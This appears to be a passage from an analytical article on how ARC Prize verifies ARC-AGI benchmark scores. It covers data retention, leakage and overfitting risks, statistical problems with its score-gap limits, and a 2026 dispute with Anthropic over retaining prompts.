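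Beger and colleagues also wrote 50 new tasks. Scores in the usual format were lower than on the public tasks, and no model passed all five parts on more than 8% of them. Unfamiliarity may be one reason, but the new tasks were probably also harder. The researchers placed them between ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 in difficulty, whereas the public training tasks are the easiest in ARC-AGI-1. They also had no proper human scores to correct for this, because they showed each task to only two or three colleagues and kept it if at least one solved it.

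## Do the verification rules settle the contamination worry?

ARC Prize's rules do a good deal to keep hidden tasks from leaking into training data, but they do much less to limit training on similar tasks, which Chollet and colleagues believe is already raising scores.

### Keeping the tasks secret

Under ARC Prize's *Official Testing Policy*, a company must agree to zero data retention before ARC Prize sends it any semi-private tasks. Anthropic's *API and data retention* defines this as not storing prompts or responses once the model has replied, so the tasks should not be available for later training. One exception is that Anthropic may keep material for up to two years if its automated safety systems flag it, though they are unlikely to flag a grid of digits. The larger weakness is that ARC Prize can't inspect a company's servers, so it has to trust the company to comply.

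A leaked request would not include the answer. The model receives the worked examples and the test input, and returns a grid. A company that kept the request would still need to solve the task before it could train on the solution. That is not much of an obstacle now that models solve more than 90% of the tasks, though it was a real one when they solved 5%.

ARC Prize also sends the tasks out often. Its *Results* page lists 38 entries from 14 developers between June 9 and November 20, 2026, and it often runs one model at several reasoning levels. Each run is another chance for someone to log tasks they shouldn't.

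ARC Prize turns off web search in its own tests because a model might put part of a task into a search query. This prevents tasks from leaking through searches, but does not affect what the model learned before the test.

Outside developers who submit their own systems may use the internet and call commercial models, so ARC Prize audits their code, looking for programs that log sensitive information or contact unknown services. An audit can catch code that saves the hidden tasks, but it can't show what a model trained on, because nobody can determine a training set from the model's weights.

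These submissions must also be open source, so other researchers can look for handwritten tricks or try the system on their own puzzles. But developers only have to publish what is needed to run the system. They could train it on ten million artificial tasks and release the weights without the tasks, and ARC Prize doesn't limit the computing power they use for pretraining. Some open-source submissions also depend on a closed model. Poetiq, for example, published its software, but that software relies heavily on Google's Gemini model.

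### Who gets tested, and who checks the tester

A commercial provider normally needs more than $10 million a month in revenue to get its model tested. ARC Prize reasons that a company with many paying customers is under pressure to build models that work generally, and would lose business if it tuned them to one benchmark.

The threshold probably keeps out firms that exist only to top a leaderboard, but it is a weak safeguard against large companies. A large company can add ARC-like puzzles to a huge training set without making the model worse at anything customers pay for. Chollet and colleagues themselves repeat the common complaint that companies have a marketing incentive to train for the test.

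Three academics review the policy: Todd Gureckis of New York University, Vishal Misra of Columbia and Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute. Mitchell co-wrote the *PotARCin* study, so the panel includes at least one published critic of how people interpret ARC scores. The panel reviews general scoring methods and data security but does not check every result. If ARC Prize suspects that a developer has targeted the hidden sets, its board consults the panel and can remove the scores or ban the developer. Training on a million home-made ARC-like tasks would presumably not count as a violation, since the public tasks exist partly for training.

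The remaining defence is to release a new version of the benchmark roughly once a year. New tasks have had no time to leak, and a new format makes practice on the old one less useful, at least until developers can practise on the new one.

Scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose quickly after its release in March 2026. In July, Claude Opus 5 set a record of 30.2%, according to ARC Prize. By November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had reached 100%, though with test software adapted to it, as Faisal (2026) notes in *ARC Prize 2026*.

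The Decoder points out that Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the format became public. The company could have paid people to label good moves in similar games, then rewarded the model for exploring and working out rules, without seeing a hidden game. The Decoder cites Witness, a private benchmark of interactive puzzle games by Guanghan Ning, as a sign that the gains may be narrow. Opus 5 scored 43.4 on it, statistically tied with Kimi K3 and Claude Fable 5.

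This evidence is weaker than it looks because ARC Prize lists no ARC-AGI-3 score for Kimi K3 or Fable 5. They might have tied with Opus 5 on that benchmark too.

### How large a gap ARC Prize accepts

ARC Prize accepts a new score from an outside submission only if the public and semi-private scores are in "good agreement". The two scores can differ by at most 10 percentage points on ARC-AGI-1, 3 on ARC-AGI-2 and 15 on ARC-AGI-3. The policy lists this requirement under its rules for submissions and does not extend it to the commercial models that ARC Prize chooses to test.

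A fixed limit in percentage points affects strong and weak systems differently. At the typical odds ratio of 1.6 from the 2024 scores, a system that solved 50% of the public ARC-AGI-1 tasks would solve about 38.5% of the semi-private ones. It would exceed the limit by 1.5 points even though its drop would be ordinary. GPT-4o, with a public score of 9%, could not have failed even if it had memorized every answer it got right.

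The 2024 rules had the same 10-point limit, but Chollet and colleagues listed the MIT and Cornell system despite its 15.3-point gap. The current policy's closest thing to an explanation is a general caveat that some previously verified submissions may not meet its criteria. A reasonable defence of the listing would have been that the hidden tasks were harder.

The 3-point limit on ARC-AGI-2 is stricter than the data can support. Each set has 120 tasks, so the two scores can differ by at most three tasks. Take a system that is equally good at both sets and solves half the tasks. The standard error of its gap is about 6.5 points, and it would fail by chance about two times in three. (This treats the sets as random draws. Matching them for difficulty should reduce the scatter somewhat.)

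A system that solved 90% of both sets on average would fail a little less than half the time, because chance differences shrink as scores approach 100%. Heavy practice on similar tasks raises both scores, so it would make a system more likely to pass.

ARC Prize does not seem to apply the limit strictly. Land's gap was just over it, and Poetiq's was well over it if its two scores are comparable, yet ARC Prize now cites Poetiq's submission as an example for others to follow. ARC Prize also seems flexible about its cost cap. The policy limits a semi-private run to $10,000, but ARC Prize reports that GPT-6 Astra's standard test on ARC-AGI-3 cost $26,000, though that figure may cover more than one run.

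ARC Prize's documents are inconsistent about which ARC-AGI-3 set is harder. According to the policy, the public games are harder than the semi-private ones, so scores should be higher on the hidden set. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper describes the public games as easier, which fits better with GPT-5.6 Sol's higher score on them. The rule still works because its 15-point limit allows moderate gaps in either direction. But scores of 60% on the public games and 48% on the hidden ones would look normal if the public games were easier, and suspicious if they were harder.

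### When a shrinking gap is a warning

ARC Prize also tracks how the gap changes over time and treats narrowing as a possible sign that the semi-private tasks have leaked or that developers have overfitted to them. The reasoning is limited but sound, because a leak would narrow the gap by raising the hidden score.

Ordinary progress has the same effect. The table shows an invented model improving on ARC-AGI-1. No tasks leak, and the hidden tasks stay harder by a constant odds ratio of 1.6.

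| Public (%) | Semi-private (%) | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 38.5 | 11.5 |
| 80 | 71.4 | 8.6 |
| 95 | 92.2 | 2.8 |
| 99 | 98.4 | 0.6 |

The gap almost disappears simply because both scores approach 100%. Real scores are already in the bottom rows of this table, with ten entries on the ARC Prize results page, from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, at exactly 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1. Tracking the odds ratio would remove the ceiling effect, but near 100% the ratio depends on one or two failed tasks and is too noisy to be much use.

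On ARC-AGI-2, a score gap near zero doesn't rule out contamination. ARC Prize matched the sets for difficulty, so the gap should be about zero whether a system has seen neither set or memorized both.

A large gap can suggest overfitting to the public tasks, while a shrinking gap can suggest that the hidden tasks have leaked. These are different problems, so ARC Prize can look for both without contradiction. But this means almost any change in the gap has both a worrying explanation and an innocent one, and the scores alone aren't enough to tell which is right.

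### Claude Fable 5 and the 30-day rule

In June 2026 Anthropic's safety rules conflicted with ARC Prize's verification rules. On June 9, the date ARC Prize gives for Claude Fable 5, Anthropic began keeping prompts and outputs from its most capable models for 30 days, even for customers that normally had zero data retention. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that some attacks are visible only across many requests. For example, an attacker may send hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden prompt in the hope that one works.

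ARC Prize refused to run its verified tests on those terms, according to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. ARC Prize offered to publish results if it could test the model without handing over the questions.

The risk from this rule was probably small. By default, no Anthropic employee can read the stored conversations. A small group of approved reviewers can open them in cases such as a safety flag, and a log records every access. Anthropic deletes the data after 30 days unless its systems have flagged it or the law requires keeping it. Anthropic also promises not to train on retained data without the customer's permission.

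Refusing was still sensible, because ARC Prize can't make a leaked task secret again, and after making an exception for Anthropic it would have found it hard to refuse one to the next company. ARC Prize also went without a verified score for a leading new model, which shows that it takes the retention rule seriously.

Zero data retention protects against accidents such as a break-in or a stored prompt ending up in the wrong database. It offers little protection against a dishonest company, because ARC Prize can't confirm that the company has stored nothing, just as it can't confirm that the company hasn't trained on what it stored.

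ARC Prize now lists Fable 5 at 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 89.2% on ARC-AGI-2. It also lists results for Fable 5.1 and 5.2, but ARC Prize's page doesn't include the terms of the tests. All three models are on Anthropic's 30-day list, though customers that Anthropic expressly authorizes are exempt. According to Constellation Research's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, Mythos 5.1 launch addresses price and data retention*, Anthropic also introduced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards in September, which it describes as giving customers the same privacy as zero data retention. ARC Prize probably tested the models under one of these arrangements. Opus 5 didn't pose this problem in July because it is not on the list.

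### The offline private set

The private set needs no such agreement because its tasks never reach an AI company. Its weakness is that repeated scoring can raise a team's result even if nobody works out what the tasks are.

Suppose a team has 100 versions of a program, all equally good in general. On a set of 100 hidden tasks, every version solves the same 30 and fails the same 50. Each version has a one-half chance of solving each of the other 20. An average version scores 40%, but the best of the 100 will typically score about 45%. If the team keeps that version, the team's score rises by about five points even though its method hasn't improved. On new tasks, that version would fall back to the average.

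Teams can then build on the winning version and repeat the process, and other teams can start from its code if it is published. With about 10,000 scores reported on the same 100 ARC-AGI-1 tasks, teams had many chances to do this, even if they learned nothing from most of the scores.

The 2025 contest drew 15,154 entries from 1,455 teams, which would have made the problem worse if ARC Prize had not moved the live leaderboard to the semi-private tasks. According to Chollet and colleagues, each team received a single score on the private tasks, and only after publishing its solution. A team could still choose a version that had scored well on the live leaderboard by luck, but that luck would not carry over to the private tasks.

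ARC Prize released the 2026 results on December 4. Yi-Chia Chen, competing as Fields Model, scored 91.25% on ARC-AGI-2's private set. The previous year's winning score was 24.03%. Faisal reports that four teams passed 85%. Their solutions are open source and can run offline. EconoTimes' *Chen's ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (2026) also describes Chen's score as an offline result on hidden tasks.

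Chen's score is also evidence that leaked semi-private tasks aren't needed to explain commercial models' scores above 90% on ARC-AGI-2. Chen's system was tested on tasks that ARC Prize does not send to AI companies, and it came within five points of the best commercial model, GPT-6.2, which has 95.8%. This doesn't prove that no leak occurred.

The offline test does not rule out practice on similar tasks. A contestant's model can train on any number of ARC-like puzzles beforehand, as NVARC's did in 2025. Other researchers can at least examine the contestants' published solutions, but they have nothing like that for GPT-6.2.

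Many ARC scores never get these checks. ARC Prize gives entries on its community leaderboard only a light review and does not verify them by default. Self-reported scores can also be based on different tasks and prompts, as ARC Prize warned when it introduced its verified label in 2025. A near-perfect score on the public ARC-AGI-3 games is especially weak evidence, because a program that replays recorded human moves gets 100% on them.
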